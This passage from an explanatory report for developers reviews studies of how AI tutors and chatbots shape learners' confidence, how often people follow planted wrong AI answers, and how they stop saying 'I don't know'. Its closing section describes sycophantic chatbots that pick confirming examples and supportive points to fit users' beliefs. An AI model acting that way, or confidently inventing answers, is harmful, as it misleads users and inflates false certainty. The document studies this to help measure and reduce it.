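Asher and colleagues studied a tutor that makes students correct their own mistakes. They recruited 400 American adults online who couldn't turn a simple problem about fencing into an equation. For example, if a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular field with a river along one side, the equation is x + 2y = 200. Participants practiced on three harder problems: a fence with a gate, one with internal dividers, and one built from materials of different prices.

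The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of feedback. The first group saw the correct equation. The second also saw a prewritten explanation and a diagram. The third saw all of these and, after a mistake, a few sentences from an AI about what had gone wrong. The fourth talked with an AI tutor, based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which withheld the answer and asked leading questions. If the person hadn't found the equation after six replies, the tutor gave it.

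Everyone rated on a six-point scale how strongly they agreed that the instruction had prepared them well, then immediately took an unaided test. Three test questions were harder versions of the practice problems. A fourth had a missing side, like the river problem, and a fifth combined several features.

| Feedback | Judgment of learning (1 to 6) | Practiced types | Missing side | Combined features |
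|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.80 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
| Prewritten explanation | 3.85 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
| Personalized explanation | 4.14 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Questioning tutor | 4.67 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

Asher and colleagues predicted that the questioning tutor would take longer and teach no more. It did take nearly twice as long (13.3 minutes against about 7), but people who used it scored 9 points higher on the practiced types than people who read explanations. This difference, 0.24 standard deviations, was barely statistically significant. No groups clearly differed on the other two questions.

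People's ratings of how much they had learned rose by 0.52 standard deviations, about twice as much as their scores on the types of problems they had practiced. They were right that the questioning tutor had prepared them better for those types, but it gave them no detectable advantage on the other two. The statement they rated covered the whole topic, so some may have wrongly assumed that the advantage extended to all of it. These ratings alone can't show whether they were overconfident.

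People who read personalized explanations rated their learning higher than people who read only the standard explanation, but scored lower on all three kinds of question. This pattern is worrying, but each difference could be due to chance, so a developer would want a larger trial before drawing a conclusion. Asher and colleagues found that people rated explanations as more effective feedback than the answer alone, though explanations didn't reliably improve their scores.

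Across all 400 people, the correlation between judgments of learning and scores on the practiced types was only 0.31. People who practiced longer tended to give slightly higher judgments (a correlation of 0.20) but score slightly lower (−0.13), probably because people who struggled took longer. Those who struggled and eventually succeeded may have given themselves too much credit. Within the questioning group, each mistake corrected with the tutor's help was associated with a judgment 0.28 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.14 for each problem solved on the first try. But scores on the practiced types were 0.41 standard deviations higher for each corrected mistake and 0.70 higher for each first-try success. The difference in scores was clear, while the difference in judgments might be due to chance.

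A delayed test would be useful because everyone took the test minutes after practicing, when the tutor's questions were still fresh. If the advantage faded within a week, the higher judgments of learning would be harder to justify.

### Chatting compared with reading

A tutor's explanations might raise confidence because of their content or because the student got them by chatting. *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of Chile that separated these possibilities by giving the same text to students who used a chatbot and students who only read. The experiment involved 102 university students and four questions: why leap years exist, how glass is made, how zippers work and why the Moon has phases. The researchers had prepared an explanation of each with ChatGPT. One group asked a customized chatbot, which replied with the prepared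 text. A second group read the same text on a screen without knowing where it came from, and a third received no explanation.

Students rated from 1 to 7 how well they could explain each topic, wrote an explanation, and then rated themselves again. As in Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth, ratings fell after people tried to explain. Chatbot users' ratings fell 0.54 points more than readers' ratings and 0.90 points more than those of students who received nothing. More of the inflation in the first ratings therefore seems to come from getting an explanation through the chatbot than from having read one at all.

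The chatbot users also wrote worse explanations than the readers. Two independent raters scored the explanations from 1 to 4, and El Ciudadano's *Engaging with ChatGPT May Enhance Learning Illusions in University Students* (2026) reports averages of 2.47 for chatbot users, 2.75 for readers and 1.8 for students with no material. The chatbot users' explanations averaged 43.8 words, against 59.6 for readers, and the preprint, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, found that their wording was less varied. Chatbot users still learned a good deal more than students with no material, and El Día's *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento* (November 2026) notes that the study's findings don't imply that studying with ChatGPT is harmful.

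Aslanov and Felmer measured the illusion by comparing two ratings from the same person rather than a rating with a score. The chatbot users' explanations got lower marks, which suggests that their second, lower rating was more accurate. Chatting was not the only difference between the two groups. The chatbot users knew that an AI had written the text, but the readers didn't. The chatbot users may also have read it less carefully because they trusted the chatbot or expected to be able to ask again. Telling half of the readers that the text came from ChatGPT would help separate these explanations.

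### Lower scores, with and without inflated confidence

In the doctoral dissertation *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, Ballotti (2026) looked for overconfidence after AI help and didn't find it. After a statistics lecture, students worked through practice problems with constant access to AI, delayed access or none. They then predicted their scores on a test without help and took it. Students with constant access predicted lower scores than students with no AI, while those with delayed access did not. Practicing with AI also lowered test scores.

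The students with AI learned less, and those with constant access also expected to do less well. Their expectations moved in the right direction, but knowing whether they were well calibrated requires comparing the sizes of the two drops. The question may have helped, because it told students to imagine a test without assistance. Students who had just relied on an AI could also see how little of the work they had done themselves. Delaying access to AI did not significantly improve learning here, although delaying access to outside help had improved calibration in Fisher and Oppenheimer's experiments.

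A study at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea had a contrasting result. According to *You Did Not Learn That With AI* (Illingworth, 2026), the researchers randomly assigned 88 students to use GPT-4o at one of three stages of working through high-school questions: understanding the concept, solving the problem or reviewing the answer. Students who used it while solving problems did better on a later test than those who used it only to understand the concept. Within the problem-solving group, however, the students who depended most on the AI scored lower, yet reported learning more and being more satisfied. The university's press release, carried by Asia Research News as *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, calls this a paradox.

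Illingworth concludes that the false confidence comes from the tool. The random assignment supports the comparison between stages but not that conclusion, because students chose how much to depend on the AI. Weaker students probably need more help and so depend on it more, and they would have scored lower anyway. If the three groups were equal in size, the finding about dependence is also based on only about 30 people. A better test would randomly assign limits on how much help each student could get and compare students' predictions with their scores.

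### Why the results differ

In these experiments, some students learned more without feeling it, some learned more but overestimated the gain, and some learned less and knew it. The tutor's role explains part of this variation. Contractor and Reyes found from ChatGPT logs that 61% of the students who used AI used it only to help with their own work, mostly by asking for explanations. Another 9% only had it do the work, and 27% did both. Graders rated the first essays of the students who delegated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when the students who had delegated wrote without AI, their essays were rated 0.14 standard deviations below those of the students who never had it. Students who asked for explanations had a smaller advantage but kept most of it on the tests.

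Students chose how to use the AI, and only six or seven of them (9%) delegated everything, but randomized experiments support the pattern. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which students used the same AI but researchers steered some of them away from getting answers from it. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six. A student who delegates an essay sees a good result and remembers no difficulty, both of which would encourage the student to think they had learned a lot.

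Explanations alone aren't enough, though. The chatbot in Chile gave only explanations, and its users still learned less than people who read the same words. Students may also need to put in effort. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, apparently the one ZDNet Korea covered. The drop in exam scores came mostly from the AI users who finished their homework fastest, while those who spent as long on it as students without AI scored just as well as them. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, so their students couldn't use the AI to finish early and leave, which may be one reason it helped them. Students at home can, and a trial with a fixed time limit won't show how that affects their learning.

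The effect of students' prior knowledge is harder to assess because several experiments deliberately recruited beginners. Asher and colleagues expected the questioning tutor to frustrate people with the least knowledge, but they found it less burdensome than reading explanations. The tutor's effects on scores and judgments of learning didn't clearly depend on prior knowledge, but all the participants had failed the screening question, so their knowledge varied little. Ballotti found that prior knowledge, math anxiety and how much students valued the subject intellectually were all related to the results. Stronger students may be able to tell an explanation they could reproduce from one they merely followed, but testing this would require a trial that includes both stronger and weaker students and measures their knowledge first.

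The last difference between the studies is whether students were tested before they judged themselves. Klopukh's students, who read science passages with an AI study guide, predicted their scores before the test and were overconfident. Contractor and Reyes's students estimated their scores afterwards and were underconfident. In the Chilean study, students rated themselves lower after writing an explanation than they had before.

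Practice problems can also work as a test, depending on how they end. In the questioning tutor's conversations, 131 of 206 mistakes ended with the person typing the correct equation, which feels like success. Ballotti's students also judged themselves after practice, but those with constant access to AI may have finished feeling that they couldn't do the problems alone.

If a developer can ask for only one judgment of learning, it should come before the test, because that is when a student at home closes the tutor and decides whether to keep studying. Asking again after the test adds one question, and a large drop from the first answer to the second is a sign that the tutor left students without a clear idea of what they could do.

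## Testing answers given with AI help, and what happens when the AI is wrong

Many people can ask an AI whenever they need an answer, unlike students taking an exam. Ideally, they would be more confident when the AI is right than when it's wrong. To test whether they are, a developer needs questions with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

Koch's claim that longer explanations raise confidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 301 Americans saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

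The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which users don't normally see. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. It separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. They were also less well calibrated than the models, mostly because they were overconfident about the multiple-choice answers. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that their explanations didn't convey.

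The amount of overconfidence in this study is a poor guide to overconfidence in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. People who assume that a chatbot is usually right would look much less overconfident on questions that it usually gets right.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the area under the curve, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies,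 a difference that could be due to chance.

The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the reply began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". But the researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, so a reply could begin "I am not sure" even when that confidence was extremely high. To estimate the effect of wording that reflected the model's internal confidence, they analysed only the responses in which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were both closer to the model's.

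Better judgments of the AI's answers didn't lead to better answers from the participants. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't raise their accuracy, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people without the relevant knowledge which answer is right. Knowing this would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask a colleague, which the experiment didn't allow.

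In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated from 0 to 100% how likely factual statements were to be true or how much they agreed with opinions, then rated them again after reading an AI's response. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed people's beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved ratings towards the AI's position, but fewer people changed sides. Some people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on, and this happened more when the AI sounded unsure. Developers who add hedges should therefore check that users still understand what the AI's answer is.

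### Explanations that raise confidence alone

An AI's explanation might be worth giving, despite its effect on confidence, if it helped people reach the right answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a visual pattern. The students answered each puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a few lines of text or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers paid them for each correct answer.

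| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised students' accuracy by 13 points but left their confidence about the same. Adding an explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate. If the students were already overconfident, the answer alone would have brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, and the explanation would have undone part of that improvement.

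Confidence rose by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Because the explanation always came last, some of the increase may have come from looking at the puzzle for a third time, just as rereading a passage made Klopukh's students more confident. A comparison group that got a third look without an explanation would have shown how much of the increase came from the extra look.

Cohen and colleagues found a very different result with verbal problems. They gave 80 students ten questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning, and showed all of them ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four wrong. Students who saw only these answers got 48.5% right, worse than the AI's 60%. Students who also saw the AI's explanations got 72.5% right. They accepted more of the AI's right answers (89% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%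 against 27.5%). Explanations written by human experts helped much less.

One reason may be that the students could check a written argument against a written question, but had to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues caution that they can't isolate the cause because the two tasks also used different models and explanations. They didn't measure confidence in the LSAT study. Even with the best explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

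These results suggest that a developer should test explanations on the product's own tasks and look separately at what people do when the AI is right and when it's wrong. Students' ratings of the explanations would not have been enough. In a larger study of the visual puzzles, 100 students rated the text explanations fairly highly for understanding and trust, but those who saw them corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes. This was the lowest rate of any group, though it could be due to chance.

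### Overestimating a score earned with ChatGPT

The study that people cite most directly for the claim that AI makes its users overconfident is *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025). It also used LSAT questions. In it, 246 people answered 20 logic questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside them on the screen, and had to send it at least one message per question. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had got right.

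People who took the test with ChatGPT averaged 13.0 right answers, compared with 9.5 for the 3,543 people who had taken it without AI in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have got 17 or 18 right, but it averaged 13.65 in the researchers' own trials. So at least part of their overestimate may have come from trust in the AI's answers rather than an inflated view of themselves.

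This first study can't show how much of the overestimate came from the AI, because it compared its participants only with people other researchers had tested years earlier under different conditions. Fernandes and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 452 people, 245 using ChatGPT and 207 working alone. They promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Alone |
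|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |

The people who worked alone overestimated their scores by just as much as those who used ChatGPT, which raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5. The bonus didn't get rid of the overestimate in either group.

Participants' confidence ratings after each question lead to a similar conclusion. On a slider from "unsure" to "certain", ChatGPT users averaged 86 for right answers and 83 for wrong ones, while people working alone averaged 78 and 73. If we treat the slider as running from 0 to 100%, the ChatGPT users were overconfident by roughly 18 points and the others by roughly 27. Both groups were poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with areas under the curve of 0.62 for ChatGPT users and 0.61 for the others.

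The researchers recruited 250 people for each group but excluded 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too quickly. This makes the comparisons less reliable, because the exclusions may have changed the kind of people left in the group without AI. Still, the study gives no sign that ChatGPT made people's estimates of their scores less accurate.

Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, mentions that half of the participants worked without AI, but not that this group overestimated itself by as much as the ChatGPT users did. Without that result, the overestimation that is ordinary on a hard test looks like an effect of the AI. The same mistake is easy to make in any product test that includes only users of the product.

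The press release also reports that people who know more about AI are more overconfident. In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores by more, but the correlation was only about 0.2. Because these were self-ratings, the result may reflect a general habit of rating oneself highly.

Fernandes and colleagues also found that the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers judge their own performance less accurately than high scorers do, disappeared with AI. Using a statistical model that allowed for chance and for everyone's general optimism, they found the pattern only in people who worked alone. However, most of the messages sent to ChatGPT were copies of the questions, and many people accepted the reply without checking it. More than half of the participants in the first study scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher.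 Scores obtained this way are a poor measure of a person's own skill, so the studies can't show whether AI improves the self-knowledge of less skilled people. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may instead have left everyone equally skilled and equally unaware.

### Following wrong answers

ChatGPT made many mistakes on the LSAT questions, but Fernandes and colleagues didn't control which questions it got wrong. Other researchers use *planted errors*, wrong AI answers that they insert to see whether people notice.

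Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems that tempt them towards a wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. On each problem, hidden instructions randomly made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

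| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 45.8% |
| Could ask the AI, which was right | 71.0% |
| Could ask the AI, which was wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the AI on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to help them think.

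At the end, people rated their overall confidence in their answers, averaging 77% with the AI and 65% without it. People who had received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. Because the AI was wrong about half the time, the group using it got about 51% right, so they were overconfident by about 26 points. People working alone were overconfident by about 20 points, so the AI added about 6 points of overconfidence.

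People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, and people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering a person's trust would make them better at noticing errors. It might just make them reject good advice along with bad.

Two further experiments, which brought the total to 1,372 people, tested the effects of a time limit and of pay combined with feedback. A limit of 30 seconds per problem made people less accurate, whether the AI was right or wrong. Paying people for right answers and telling them after each problem whether they had been correct improved their performance, but wrong advice still made it worse.

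*Surrender* may be too strong a word for some of this behavior. People who can't solve a problem are sensible to accept the answer of an assistant that is usually right. The experiments show only that people didn't notice when this assistant was unusually bad. They also used problems that people can check with a little arithmetic. Many questions people ask an AI can't be checked that way, and the alternative to accepting its answer is often to admit that one doesn't know.

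### Losing the option of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether people still admit they don't know something when an AI offers an answer. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They typed their answers and could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

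The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. They wanted it to be wrong because, with a reliable model, a fall in "I don't know" answers might only have meant that people had learned the answer.

In Study 1a, people in one group could ask the model about each question and see its live reply. The model failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so in the later studies the researchers used recorded replies, choosing one at random from three for each question. Studies 2 to 4 also tested whether money made people more careful. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing for saying they didn't know. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question.

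| Study | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

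In every study, people almost never answered "I don't know" when they had the AI. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as supplying answers where people would have said "I don't know."

People seem to have copied the AI nearly every time. Marcoccia and colleagues describe the 18 recorded replies as incorrect, but their list of acceptable answers includes one of them, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green. Another reply is that the football uniform is white with dark blue trim, and "white" is acceptable for that question. Somebody who copied every reply would therefore have got about 6% or 11% right, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform. Without payment, the groups with AI got 7% to 11% right.

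Only Study 2 measured confidence. After each question, people rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI, who got 28% right, and 75.9 for people with AI, who got 10% right. Average overconfidence was therefore about 2 points without AI and about 66 with it. The average confidence for the group without AI may be a little unreliable, because it isn't clear what a confidence rating means when someone has just typed "I don't know".

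The most striking numbers come from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% in "I don't know" answers is from Study 1b, which didn't measure confidence. The rise in confidence is from Study 2, where only 17% of answers without AI were "I don't know". The paper is also inconsistent about the size of that rise. Its abstract says confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the groups who were paid for accuracy (37.7 to 73.5), while its discussion says it rose about two and a half times, which fits the unpaid groups.

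### What payment changed

Marcoccia and colleagues expected that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that the AI would weaken this effect. In Study 2, payment didn't clearly change how often people said it. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten the rule, so in Study 3 they repeated it before every question. Payment then raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. The AI didn't clearly weaken the effect of payment in any study, but even people who stood to lose money said "I don't know" far less often with the AI.

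Payment had a clearer effect on how people used the AI. It reduced the number of questions on which they consulted it, out of six, from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Among people who had the AI, payment raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three studies. People could evidently do somewhat better without the AI's advice when they had a reason to try, though they still did worse than people who never saw it.

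Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, so it made sense for people with the AI who were about 74% sure to answer. Their mistake was being too confident. Based on the shares of right and wrong answers in Study 2, people with the AI would have lost about 38 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without it.

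Asking people to rate their confidence may also have made them less likely to say "I don't know". Without AI or payment, people said it to 17% of questions in Study 2, which asked for a confidence rating after each question, and to 32% to 44% in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the rating encouraged guessing because people could mark a guess as doubtful. A developer who wants to measure both confidence and how often people say "I don't know" could ask only half of the participants for ratings.

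All five studies used the same six questions and an AI that was almost always wrong. The researchers checked some stronger models in July 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all got Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the other films. People using one of these models would have been right to replace many of their "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, but it would be surprising if people trusted a good AI less than a bad one.

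### Whether people learn from the AI's mistakes

People might become more careful as they see an AI make mistakes. The participants in the film studies couldn't find out that the answers were wrong, and people outside the laboratory often can't either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares people who received feedback on the AI's advice with people who didn't. By the last trials without feedback, talking with the AI changed people's answers in 89% of cases where they started out unsure and 44% where they started out confident.

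Feedback helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI, but their reliance fell to about chance (21%) only when they had been very confident in their own answer and had learned that the AI was consistently unhelpful. People who know little about a subject therefore need more than feedback, because they lack the knowledge to answer on their own when they learn that the AI is unreliable.

Test participants who find out after each question whether they were right will probably become better calibrated than real users, who seldom find out. The developer should therefore leave this feedback out of the test unless the product provides it.

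### From vulnerability to average harm

Studies that plant errors in AI answers show how people react when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. An AI that makes one mistake in a thousand answers may do little harm on average, even if each mistake misleads nearly everyone, while a less persuasive AI that makes frequent mistakes may do more.

To estimate the average effect, a developer has to measure accuracy and confidence separately for right and wrong AI answers, then weight the results by the product's real error rate. If e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then:

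overconfidence = (1 − e) × (confidence − accuracy when the AI is right) + e × (confidence − accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Suppose people answer correctly 90% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, and are always 90% confident. Their overconfidence is zero when the AI is right and 70 percentage points when it is wrong.

| AI's error rate | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
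|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.6% | +1.4 points |
| 10% | 83% | +7 points |
| 50%, as in many experiments | 55% | +35 points |

The same people's overconfidence differs greatly across the three rows. If a product errs 2% of the time, a developer who planted errors in half of the answers and reported 35 points of overconfidence would exaggerate its harm by a factor of 25.

Whether the AI improves calibration also depends on the comparison group. Suppose people without the AI get 60% right and are 65% confident, making them overconfident by 5 points. The AI would then improve calibration if it was wrong 2% of the time and worsen it if it was wrong 10% of the time. The two groups would be equally overconfident at an error rate of about 7%.

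Shaw and Nave's results can be weighted in the same way. People with the AI were 77% confident, and were right 71.0% of the time when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time and nothing else had changed, they would have been overconfident by about 10 points, half as much as people working alone. By this calculation, people with the AI would be more overconfident than people working alone only if it was wrong more than about a third of the time. Confidence would probably have been higher with a better AI, so the true threshold is likely lower. The film studies can't be weighted because they don't show how people behave when the AI is usually right.

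Average overconfidence can be small even when there is a serious problem. In the example with a 2% error rate, people are overconfident by only 1.4 points overall, but they are just as sure of the wrong answers as of the right ones. If the answers are about drug doses, this is serious even though only one in fifty is wrong. A developer should therefore report the result for wrong answers as well as the weighted average.

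The error rate has to come from the questions users actually ask, because a rate from a standard benchmark may be too high or too low, as in the dispute over Google's AI Overviews. An AI tends to make more mistakes on some kinds of question than on others, so it is better to weight each kind separately. People may also know less about the questions the AI gets wrong. If so, planting errors in easy questions will make people look better at noticing mistakes than they are.

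One way to avoid this problem is to use mistakes the product has made. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the models' unaltered answers included six right and four wrong. Real mistakes also have the wording and explanations that users would see. An error written by a researcher may be too obvious or, like the deceptive assistant's answers in the video study, more persuasive than the product's usual mistakes.

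Planting many errors can also change people's behavior if they begin to suspect the AI, but planting very few leaves little to measure. If 100 people answer 20 questions each and the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the trial will have only about 40 wrong AI answers. Adding one more wrong answer for each person would raise this to about 140 while keeping the error rate at about 7%. The extra error should come at a random point in the second half of the session, because people may be more careful with the first few answers than they would be after a month of use.

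All of these tests use errors that the AI introduces. They don't cover cases where the AI agrees with a mistake the user has already made, which need a separate test.

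## Testing whether an agreeable AI inflates certainty

A person who asks an AI about a mistaken belief may come away surer of it. Researchers call an AI's tendency to favor what its user already believes *sycophancy*. A sycophantic AI may drop a correct answer when the user objects, praise poor work, or mention mostly the facts that fit the user's view. This last habit is the hardest to catch, because every sentence can be true.

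### How true examples can mislead

Dora, an imagined learner of French, knows *la plage* (the beach) and *la page*, and suspects that nouns ending in *-age* are feminine. Most are in fact masculine, like *le fromage*. She tells a chatbot her rule and asks for examples. It replies with *la cage*, *la rage* and *une image*, all feminine.

Suppose Dora had given her rule a probability of 0.5. If the rule is right, every such noun is feminine. If it is wrong, she assumes, about half of them are. Each feminine example is therefore twice as likely if the rule holds, and three in a row are eight times as likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new belief:

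(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/8) = 8/9

Dora's confidence has risen from 50% to 89%. But if the chatbot picks examples to fit whatever rule a user proposes, it would have shown her three feminine nouns whether or not her rule was true. The examples are then no evidence for the rule, and her confidence should have stayed at 50%. Her only mistake was to treat them as a random sample. If she had allowed an even chance that the chatbot was picking examples to suit her, she would have ended at 64%.

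Batista and Griffiths (2026), *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proves a general version of this. A user who reasons by Bayes' rule moves towards the truth if the chatbot draws its examples from the world. If it draws them from the user's guess instead, each user becomes more certain, while the share of users who hold each belief stays the same on average. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which the user then proposes a bolder version of the idea, the AI endorses that too, and the cycle repeats.

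### Guessing a number rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. They stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and got another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. They gave three guesses in all.

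The chatbot's sequences all obeyed the true rule, but the researchers varied how it chose them. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
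| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on choosing examples, did about as badly as those whose chatbot always confirmed their guess. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to praise people's thinking, and 11.8% of the group found the rule. Praise therefore seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples.

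The average rise in confidence was small. The paper reports changes in confidence but not its level, so we can't calculate how overconfident anyone was. The clearest sign of harm is among people who ended with a wrong rule, whose confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones.

The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that an ordinary chatbot is a much worse source of evidence than a random sample, but not that people would have been better off alone. The random group's results are less reliable because 16% of its members never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences.

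### When advice brought people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included people who worked alone, and they found the opposite of what most researchers expected. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and shares. In one task, somebody had drawn a red marble from either a mostly red bag (60% red) or a mostly blue one (40% red), and the blue bag was twice as likely to have been chosen. Participants estimated the chance that the marble came from the red bag, and the correct answer was 43%.

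Before each decision, people said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or first chatted for about three minutes with an AI based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In a third condition, the researchers told the AI to help people feel confident in their leaning. Each person went through all three conditions, on different tasks.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic. Of the points it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the extra-agreeable version. If people had taken these points at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart. The table shows changes compared with no chat, in standard deviations, adjusted for differences between tasks and people.

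| | Ordinary AI | Extra-agreeable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Size of errors, where there was a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty about the decision, where there was a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the decision, on matters of preference | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap in confidence that the initial leaning was right | −0.05 | +0.12 |

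The ordinary AI narrowed the gap between people, made them more accurate and left them surer of their decisions. Only the extra-agreeable AI made people surer of their initial positions, and its effects on the gap and on errors were too small to distinguish from zero. It made people just as certain of their decisions as the ordinary AI did, but it may have improved their accuracy less. The evidence for that difference in accuracy is weak, because without the adjustment the two versions reduced errors by similar amounts.

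Some of the added certainty was justified, since errors fell. It is unclear whether all of it was, because a rise of 0.14 standard deviations in certainty and a fall of 0.12 in errors are on different scales. A developer who repeats these tasks could settle this by comparing each person's stated certainty with how often their answers fall within the range they were asked about.

Before the results were out, Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic AI would push people apart. The survey had just mentioned sycophancy, which may have encouraged that prediction.

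### Do users allow for the slant?

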